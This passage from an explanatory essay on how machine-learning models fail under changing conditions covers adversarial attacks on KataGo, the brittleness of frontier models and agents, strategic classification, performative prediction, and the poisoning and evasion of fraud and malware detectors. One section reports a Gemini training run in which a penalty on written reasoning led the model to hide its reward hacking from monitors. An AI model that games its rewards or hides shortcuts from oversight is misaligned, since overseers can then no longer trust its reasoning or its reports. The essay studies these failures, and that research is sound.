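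A simplified model shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and bases its decision on whether the total is above zero. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each pixel's change so that all the effects add up. This shifts the total by 1, a hundred times as far, even though each pixel still changes by only 0.01. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way.

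Chance details of training can determine which small changes make a model fail. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple type of network mathematically and found that a small shift aimed at one model could triple its error while hardly affecting another model with the same test score. A randomly drawn test set would almost never include such a shift. Held-out accuracy estimates a model's performance on typical cases but gives little information about the worst case someone could find by searching. Real opponents also change tactics in response to new defences.

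### KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

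Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights. The first version won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

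A second attacker exploits a deeper weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. With 4,096 visits per move, more than enough to beat the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before losing the ring.

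The attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. That doesn't establish that a beginner could do the same, although *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that novices can easily be taught to defend against the attack. The attacker also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other Go programs without any training against them, so the weakness isn't specific to one training run.

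KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and got its win rate back to 47%. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns improving over nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's network design was to blame.

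| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the best new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. Every defence worked well against the attacks its developers already had, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

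The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so a current one may do better.

### Whether more capable models are less brittle

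KataGo was very strong on average but had a serious weakness. However, it plays only one game and was trained mostly by playing against itself. A general model with much broader training might have fewer such weaknesses, and the robot tests offer some support for this.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model not built for robots, came close to a perfect score on the LIBERO family of tests, which includes the altered tasks that the robot models of 2025 failed. Astra also matched or beat the best published result on most of the study's 12 sets of tasks. It worked from notes it had written during earlier practice, and the researchers found that such preparation helps less as tasks move away from the material it covers. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a small trial in which Astra still completed some tasks after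 the researchers reversed the robot's directions of movement. In one successful attempt, it noted that its estimate of forward and back was reversed.

Specialised robot models remain brittle. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of one such model, GR00T-N1.7, fell from 59.5% to 16.5% as the researchers added more noise to the reported position of the robot's hand.

General models also perform worse under less favourable conditions. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them as controllers of a simulated robot, without task-specific notes. OpenAI's Astra scored 0.99 out of 1 on following instructions. Its score dropped by 0.13 when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and by 0.32 when they degraded the camera images. The degraded images lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.77 and that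 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.20. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since the degradation included missing frames and a partly covered lens. Rewording removes no information, so Astra's 0.13 drop is better evidence of brittleness.

The newest models also make occasional mistakes on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4%. People averaged 90.8% on the original question in each group. The estimated rate of getting all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, was 92.4% for Astra and 73.7% for Fable.

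If errors were independent and equally likely on every try, the single-try scores would imply rates of only about 70% and 34%. The actual rates are higher because the errors are concentrated on particular questions. In most groups where one of the 12 best models made any error, it erred on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. This fits the definition of brittleness well, because a small change to the question makes an otherwise reliable model fail. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that the researchers had changed, and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

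The test probably overstates how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had failed. Many models also failed the same question within a group, so some variants may simply be harder.

Agents rely on more than the user's question, and any of their inputs can change. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the descriptions of tools by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors. Each altered task still had a solution. All ten models did worse, with average relative losses of 21.8% on one set of tasks and 26.4% on the other. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the rest on average, but with only ten models the link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant.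 Two DeepSeek models with almost the same capability score lost 4.4% and 46.6% on the same tasks.

Obvious faults may be easier for agents to handle than subtle ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most models recover well from tool errors and timeouts, but that rewording caused marked drops for several models on open-ended research tasks. In a closer study of one model, Xu and colleagues found that a misleading tool description did about four times as much harm as adding or removing a tool. A missing tool produces an error message that the agent can react to, but a false description may produce none.

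The largest recent failures come from shopping agents. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online shops built in two versions with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used common sales techniques such as sponsored listings and fees that appear late. Agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the shops with sales techniques. Newer models did better. With the sales techniques and little reasoning, GPT-5 never chose the best product in the general shop, while GPT-5.5 did so in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. With more reasoning, Sol reached 90%.

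But with a larger catalogue of 2,112 products, Sol's success rate fell from 90% in the neutral shop to zero in 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. Instructions to establish the user's goal before browsing and check the choice before buying raised its success rate to 80%, so the model could do the task but did not do it unprompted. The large shop had only five tasks. The study also did not include the GPT-6 models, so this failure may already be out of date.

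On most of these tests, newer models are less brittle than older ones, but size alone does not reliably predict brittleness. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changed the names and numbers in maths problems, found that larger models were more robust in one family and less robust in another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Llama model nearly nine times as large as another was no less sensitive to the character that separated the examples in its prompt. Those Llama models are old, but the result shows that a model can have a higher average score without being more stable.

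How an operator runs a model also affects how brittle it is. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 16 correct answers in a row fell by 18 to 20 percentage points when they set it to reason less. An operator who lowers that setting to save money may therefore get a less reliable model than they would expect from the published score.

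## Incentives: how people change when a model judges them

Once a model bases decisions on a shortcut, or on any other sign that people can change, the people affected have a reason to change it. A borrower who hears that a lender's software favours customers who make many phone calls can make more calls. Borrowers start changing their behaviour only after the lender starts using the model, so the data collected for training and testing can't include the change. Researchers call this kind of drift a model-induced shift, or a performative effect.

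### Strategic classification

One way to analyse this reaction is as a game with two moves. An institution commits to a rule that turns a person's features *x* into a decision. Each person then chooses whether to present different features, *x′*, at some cost. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this game in 2016 under the name strategic classification. A person changes her features when

*u*(*x′*) − *u*(*x*) > *c*(*x′*, *x*)

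where *u* is the value to her of the decision that the features bring, and *c* is the cost of the change. If several changes would pay, she picks the one with the largest gain after costs.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 60, and a loan is worth €310 to each applicant. Applicants discover a way to raise their scores for €20 a point without becoming any more likely to repay. An applicant will pay for up to 15 points, which cost €300, but not for 16, which cost €320. Everyone with a true score of 45 to 59 moves up to 60, and the bank lends to people it meant to refuse.

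A bank that expects this can raise the threshold to 75. Only people with a true score of at least 60 will then find it worth reaching, so the bank lends to exactly the group it wanted. But applicants with true scores of 60 to 74 now spend up to €300 each on a loan they would otherwise have received without any effort.

The higher threshold works only because everyone pays the same amount to raise their score. Applicants who pay €10 a point can add 30 points and pass with a true score of 45. Those who pay €40 a point can add only seven and need a true score of 68. The bank then accepts someone at 45 and refuses someone at 67, and moving the threshold does not correct the order. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) finds the same pattern for rules that add up weighted features. Predictions become less accurate when some people can manipulate their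 features more easily than others. If everyone can manipulate equally well, accuracy stays the same, although people may spend a lot on manipulation.

A good rule can also be hard to compute. According to a later version of the same study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), Hardt and colleagues proved that designing a near-optimal rule is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in every case, but they also found a fast method for certain cost functions.

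Some people respond by choosing whether to take part, as home sellers could by turning down Zillow's lower offers. Others go beyond the behaviour the game covers. For example, a borrower who raises her score without intending to repay gains from the bank's error, so there is no sharp line between strategic behaviour and an attack.

### Gaming and improvement

An applicant games a rule when she changes her features without changing the outcome the rule is meant to predict. She improves when the change also makes the good outcome more likely. For example, a student who studies for a test raises both her score and her knowledge.

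Some cases are harder to classify. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The number predicted success because families that value knowledge own more books, and buying books to raise the prediction doesn't make a family value knowledge. If the children read the books, though, part of the predicted gain may be real.

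Gaming causes concept drift, because the same features now predict a different outcome. If applicants with a score of 60 used to repay nine times in ten, that rate will fall once applicants who would otherwise score 45 game their way to 60. Improvement is closer to covariate shift. A borrower who pays off an old debt may get a higher score and also become a safer customer, so the model is still right about her. The bank sees a higher score in both cases and can tell them apart only by the repayment record, which arrives months or years later.

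Many institutions try to avoid gaming by using only features that seem hard to fake. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats every feature as either impossible to manipulate or completely open to it, whereas people can change most behaviour with some effort or expense. Manipulation can also carry useful information. A borrower with a steady income can keep a minimum balance in her account more easily than one without, so a rule that rewards the balance may attract the right people. In the 2020 simulations, predictions became more accurate when ease of manipulation was correlated with the outcome the policymaker wanted to predict.

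### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the familiar wording of his law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The argument for the law has four premises. First, a measure is useful because it correlates with something the institution cares about but can't observe in time. Second, once decisions depend on the measure, people gain by raising it. Third, raising it is easier than changing the thing it stands for. Fourth, how much people raise it varies for reasons unrelated to that thing. If all four are true, the measure becomes less informative.

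A model that has passed its test satisfies the first premise. The second requires people to know or guess the measure, so many firms keep their rules secret. Secrecy protects them only partly, because customers can work out a rule by trial and error or hear about it from others. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving in digital accounts.

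Whether the third premise is true depends on the measure. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport them by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look less wealthy. Hiding a television from an interviewer takes almost no effort and leaves the household as rich as before. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for welfare, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Both cases, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, involve official questionnaires and formulas rather than trained models, but the incentive is the same. The premise is false for measures that people can hardly change, or can change only by really improving.

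The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. In the bank example, when everyone could add the same 15 points, a higher threshold restored the original decisions. A measure can even improve if the right people find it easiest to raise. The usual wording of the law is therefore too strong. Many measures get worse when they become targets, but how much worse depends on how hard it is for different people to change them.

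### The Kenyan phone experiment

Some lenders in Kenya and elsewhere calculate credit scores from data on how people use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates such a lender but pays rewards instead of making loans, and recruited 1,557 people for an experiment with it. The online appendix to their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), describes how the experiment worked.

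The participants were adults in Kenya who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each week the app gave them a randomly chosen challenge. In control weeks they received a small payment and had no incentive to change their behaviour. In other weeks the app paid or charged them for one kind of behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text message sent in the evening. Because the amounts were random, the researchers could estimate how strongly each behaviour responded to money.

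They assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* actions costs ½*cd*², so each further action costs more than the last. Someone who receives *b* for each action then adds *b*/*c* actions. A low *c* means the behaviour is easy to manipulate.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c*, in US cents | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text messages received | 0.037 | 27 |
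| Calls made | 0.480 | 2 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.929 | 0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and ignores differences between people. It shows why a lender should be wary of counting text messages, even if they predict income well in old data. Participants who described themselves as good with technology found manipulation easier, so the differences in difficulty that caused the harm in the bank example also exist in practice.

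With these estimates, the researchers could train a rule for the behaviour they expected after deployment. An ordinary linear rule chooses a constant α and a weight β to make the squared errors on natural behaviour *x* as small as possible. For a single behaviour, their "strategy-robust" rule instead minimises the average of

[*y* − α − β(*x* + β/*c*)]²

The term β/*c* is the amount of manipulation that the weight itself causes. A large weight on an easily changed behaviour therefore increases the expected error, and the training procedure shifts weight to behaviours that are harder to change.

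In the final phase, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned an ordinary rule or a strategy-robust one. They also varied how much participants knew about the rule. Some received no explanation, while others saw the exact formula and sliders that calculated the payment for any pattern of phone use.

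Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosing the formula reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of strategy-robust rules, which anticipate manipulation, by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The experiment is good evidence that anticipating manipulation helps, but its estimate of how much is imprecise. The robust method avoided 59% of the loss from disclosure, with a standard error of 18.7 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of it.

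The benefit probably varies with what the rule predicts. Using their estimated model of behaviour, the researchers calculated that disclosure would raise the typical error of an ordinary rule for income from $3.57 to $3.88, but the robust rule's only from $3.58 to $3.59. For intelligence, disclosure would hardly affect either rule. A robust rule for income that took its costs from a survey of hypothetical questions, instead of the experiment, kept most of the benefit, with an error of $3.64 after disclosure. These errors are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that a lender might not need a long experiment to get a usable estimate of the costs.

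The experiment has limits. The average weekly payout was about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, so the results may not apply to mortgages, which people would work harder to get. The app told participants that their phone use affected their pay, whereas borrowers may not know that their phone use matters. The experiment also used a simple linear method as its comparison. However, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had deployed such rules on people who were actually trying to manipulate them.

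### When the party that responds is an AI system

A model in training can also change in response to a rule. Developers score a language model's attempts at a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Sometimes the easiest way to score highly is an unwanted shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Exploiting such shortcuts is called reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for reward hacking.

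Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

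If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacks had increased.

This is gaming in the sense defined above, because the reasoning was the measure of the shortcut, and the model lost less reward by changing its words than by giving up the shortcut. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since training could favour silent shortcuts simply by rewarding them more. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused their decline. The evidence that the penalty increased hacking itself is weaker, since shortcuts can become more common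 during training for other reasons.

### Performative prediction

A model can change its own data even when nobody tries to manipulate it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest route after a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, the route becomes congested and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of such effects. They write θ for the settings that define a model and *D*(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using it. *D* is the distribution map, and in ordinary machine learning it would return the same distribution for every θ. When it doesn't, a developer has to judge each model on the data that the model itself brings about:

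performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from *D*(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Strategic classification is a special case in which *D*(θ) consists of people's features after each person has made her best change.

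Suppose a website publishes a forecast θ of the average rent per square metre, and landlords raise their prices in response. The average would be €10 without a forecast and is 10 + εθ with one, where ε measures how strongly landlords react. Each month the website replaces its forecast with the latest average.

If ε is 0.5, the forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. A forecast of 20 is correct, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining doesn't change it. If ε is 1.2, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they grow without limit. The equation still has a solution at −50, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it, and rent can't be negative.

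### Why retraining can converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's settings change by one unit, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger γ means that, for a given set of data, the loss rises more steeply as the settings move away from the best ones. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. When β is large, a small shift in the data can change the model a lot.

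Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, the distance shrinks every time. In the rent example the loss is the squared error, so β and γ are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1. At ε = 0.5 the distance to 20 halves each month, from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining may also converge in some cases that violate it. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of their assumptions is dropped, retraining can fail to settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, as drivers might swap between two roads if each day's advice was based on the previous day's traffic.

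The guarantee also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. People may respond more strongly once they have learned a rule, so an estimate of ε from the first month can be too low. An institution that knows how people respond needn't wait for retraining to converge. In the rent example, forecasts of 10 and 15 lead to averages of 15 and 17.5. The website could infer from these that ε is 0.5 and publish 20 straight away, if landlords keep responding in proportion.

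Even a process that converges can do a lot of damage first. The 2020 paper by Björkegren and colleagues simulates a case, chosen to show how standard methods can fail, in which the most predictive of three behaviours is also the easiest to manipulate. After each round, people adapt to the new rule and the policymaker retrains on all the data collected so far.

| Rule | Squared error if nobody adapts | Squared error after people adapt |
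|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear rule | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| After one retraining | 3.3 | 626 |
| After two | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| After 1,000 | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 9.2 | 1.94 |

Retraining removed most of the error within two rounds but needed about 1,000 rounds to match the strategy-robust rule. When the policymaker used only the latest round of data, the rule alternated between high and low weights and never settled. On data from before deployment (middle column), the robust rule's error is more than 30 times that of the ordinary rule, so a developer who relied on a held-out test would reject the rule that works best in use. The simulation assumes perfect information and immediate retraining, conditions that few institutions meet.

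### Stable and optimal models

In the rent example, the stable forecast of 20 is also optimal. It equals the average it produces, and the only remaining error comes from differences between flats, which the forecast doesn't affect.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The model predicts ½ + θ*X*, so a more confident prediction makes the coin more biased. θ is μ/(1 − ε) in the stable model and μ/(1 − 2ε) in the optimal one.

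With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 63.3% when *X* is +1, which is the true chance once the prediction has had its effect. The optimal model predicts 70%, although the true chance is then only 65%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.230 compared with 0.232, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

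The gap between the two models is small when the data respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. The example also shows that "optimal" refers only to the developer's loss. A lender predicting loan defaults, for instance, could reduce its prediction error by making risky customers more certain to default.

### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

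Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change outcomes without anyone intending it. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make her more likely to default, even though her features haven't changed. If she defaults, that appears to confirm the prediction.

Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 100 patients an 80% risk of death with full treatment, so 20 of them would survive if treated. If doctors respond by withdrawing life support from all of them, all 100 die. The model now appears to have underestimated the risk, and retraining raises its prediction to 100%. The new model is performatively stable because it correctly predicts the deaths that follow from its own use. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 100%, even though 20 patients who could have lived have died.

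Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, and often that is the aim. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, some of those students graduate despite the prediction.

A sepsis alert can appear less accurate because doctors act on it. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents 20 of those cases. The alert's measured precision is then 20%, although 40% of the patients were in danger. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, its risk estimates for similar patients will fall by half. Some of the alerts will stop, doctors will treat fewer of these patients early, and more of them will develop sepsis.

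Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default risk separately for each rate. A hospital could likewise predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. To learn how much difference treatment makes, it needs records of similar patients who were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival. If doctors withdraw life support from every patient above a certain score, the hospital has no such records for those patients and can't discover that one in five would have survived.

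## Adversarial adaptation: opponents who study the system

Adversarial adaptation is a deliberate change of behaviour by an opponent who gains when the system errs. A thief with a stolen card, for example, gains only if the bank's fraud check makes a mistake. A borrower who games a credit score is different, because he may still repay the loan, and then the bank gains too. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early version of the study by Hardt and colleagues, makes the same distinction. It sets aside older models of spam and network intrusion, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because a college and a good student both benefit when the college admits her.

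Opponents also keep changing their methods. Applicants may learn a rule and settle on a response, but criminals can test a screen repeatedly and look for a new weakness whenever the bank fixes an old one. They may get past an unchanged screen more often in its tenth week than in its first, so the proof that retraining converges does not apply while they are still searching.

### Evasion, probing and poisoning

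In evasion, an opponent alters an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. The adversarial photographs described earlier are one form, but most evasion is cruder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used images, videos and deepfakes of others to claim unemployment benefits.

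Probing means submitting cases to learn how the system responds. An opponent learns most if the system returns a score, but can learn something even from a bare refusal. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques can evade a model after fewer than 1,000 queries in typical tests. Some attackers build a substitute model instead of querying the real system, because an input that fools one model often fools another.

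Poisoning targets the training data, so it can affect every later decision. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris distinguish attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy from those that plant a hidden weakness the attacker can trigger later. They also describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages through their conversations with it. A system that screens payments and retrains on its own records is similarly vulnerable. If customers fail to notice small thefts, the bank records them as legitimate payments, and the next version learns to let such payments through.

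### Why moving second is an advantage

Brückner and Scheffer described the contest as a game in 2011, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a paper on Bayesian methods, explains. The defender commits to a model *h*. The opponent observes it and chooses the attack *a* that suits him best. Write *L*(*h*, *a*) for the defender's loss, and suppose that the opponent gains whatever the defender loses. Then

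min over *h* of [max over *a* of *L*(*h*, *a*)] ≥ max over *a* of [min over *h* of *L*(*h*, *a*)]

The left side is the defender's loss when she commits first, and the right side is her loss when the opponent commits first. Committing first is never better for her, because the second mover can choose the best reply to a known decision.

Suppose a bank's analysts can check either card payments or transfers each day. The bank loses €10,000 if they check the channel the criminals are using and €100,000 if they check the other. A bank with a fixed, known policy loses €100,000 every day. If the criminals had to commit first, the bank would lose only €10,000 a day.

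The bank can recover part of the difference by tossing a coin each morning. Even if the criminals know about the coin, as long as they can't see the result, the bank loses €55,000 on average whichever channel they use. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for classifiers. If neither side randomises and attacks carry even a small penalty, there is no pair of choices that both sides would want to keep. The paper also proves that some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case than any single fixed one. On a standard set of small photographs, its mixture was right 55% of the time under adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a model trained on adversarial examples. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that when both sides can randomise, the two sides of the inequality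 become equal. Moving second then brings no advantage, but the opponent can still do a lot of damage, as in the bank's case, where the average loss is still €55,000.

Economists often associate this type of game with a first-mover advantage. In the standard example, which Kehrenberg and colleagues mention, a company commits to a level of production and its competitors have to adjust. Commitment helps because the companies' interests only partly conflict, so the leader can steer its competitors towards an outcome that suits it. The lender that raised its threshold to 75 gained in the same way, because applicants with low scores no longer found manipulation worthwhile. A thief shares no such interest with a bank, but the bank can still deter him if its defences make the attack cost more than it earns.

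### How long a repair lasts

In practice both sides move many times, so speed matters as well as order. Suppose opponents adopt a new tactic every *T* days and the defender needs *L* days to obtain labels and update the system. If each tactic works until the update arrives, and *L* is less than *T*, the system is exposed for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time.

With *T* = 30 and *L* = 10, the system is exposed for a third of the time. With *T* = 10, it is exposed all the time, because each update arrives just as the opponents abandon the tactic it stops. In the earlier example of concept drift, a new deception cut the payment screen's recall from 80% to 52%. If every new tactic did the same, average recall would be about 71% with *T* = 30 and 52% with *T* = 10.

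Opponents may also keep using a tactic until a repair stops it. If they then need *S* days to find another weakness, the cycle lasts *L* + *S* days and the exposed share is *L*/(*L* + *S*). With *L* = 10 and *S* = 20, this is again a third. The bank could reduce it to a fifth by halving *L* or by doubling *S*, for example by limiting how often anyone can test the screen. The calculation is simplified, since a real update rarely stops a tactic completely and several groups of criminals may be active at once.

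Slow labeling is a common reason why *L* is long. *DRMD* (2025), a study of malware detection, cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's Play Store and that an average company can manually review 80 a day. At that rate, a company would need 125 days to review 10,000 apps. Both estimates are several years old, but they explain why defenders label only a small selection.

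Russian and Ukrainian forces have gone through several of these cycles with drones. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. When drone makers moved to frequencies the jammers did not cover, the other side built jammers that did. From 2024 both armies increasingly used drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. They also fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after the link fails. But a cable can snag or break, and camouflage or decoys may mislead the tracking software. For the armies, *L* includes the time to build and deliver new equipment, so it can be considerably shorter when a change needs only software.

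### Fraud screening at Amazon

Amazon has tried to shorten *L* by updating its fraud screening whenever it learns the true outcome of an order. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that adds up risk scores from several models, each multiplied by a weight. After each labelled order, the weights change as follows:

new weights = old weights + *aK*(*z* − *y*)

Here *z* is 1 for a fraud and 0 for an honest order, and *y* is the system's predicted probability of fraud. An accurate prediction leaves the weights almost unchanged. *K* determines how the correction is divided among the models and is larger when the system is less certain of its weights. A higher *a* makes the latest order count for more.

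The system has to decide which orders to pass and which to send to an investigator. Butler and colleagues derive the dividing line from the expected profit of each choice. An order of value *v* should pass if its probability of fraud is below

(*vm* + *c* + *f*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

where *m* is the profit margin, *d* the share of the value lost to an undetected fraud, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer. Take a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, $5 for an investigation and $20 for annoyance. A $50 order then passes with a risk of up to 43%, but a $500 order only with a risk of up to 14%.

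Fraudsters who test the system find out roughly where this line is, and their orders tend to gather just below it. FraudFox therefore gives a labelled order a weight of βe^(−α*D*), where *D* is its distance from the line and α and β are settings that Amazon can adjust. The closest orders count most, so the system learns fastest where opponents are likely to be. This could also make poisoning easier, because unreported frauds just below the line would count heavily as honest orders.

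Butler and colleagues report a visible fall in fraud losses after Amazon introduced FraudFox, but they give no amounts. They also simulated a sudden change in which a nearly perfect model and a nearly useless one swapped places. Losses stayed high when the weights were fixed but came back down when they were updated, and faster forgetting of old data made losses fall sooner. The swap happened only once and was not a response to the defence, so the simulation is evidence that FraudFox copes with drift, but not that it can keep up with an opponent who adapts.

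### Malware detectors tested in time order

Researchers have tracked malware detectors over longer periods. They usually report the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The payment screen in the first example would score 0.42. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published scores of up to 0.99 were inflated, partly because researchers had ignored the order in which apps appeared.

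In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested Drebin, a well-known malware detector, on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin scored 0.85 when they split apps from all years at random between training and testing, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following years. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data. A detector in use has to detect families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

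In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the record to 2025. One standard detector, trained on apps from 2013, had an F1 score of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on average after that. Updating with 400 newly labelled apps a month helped under the better of two methods, which started at 0.96 and still scored 0.71 on apps from 2018 onwards. The other method fell to 0.21 with the same number of labels.

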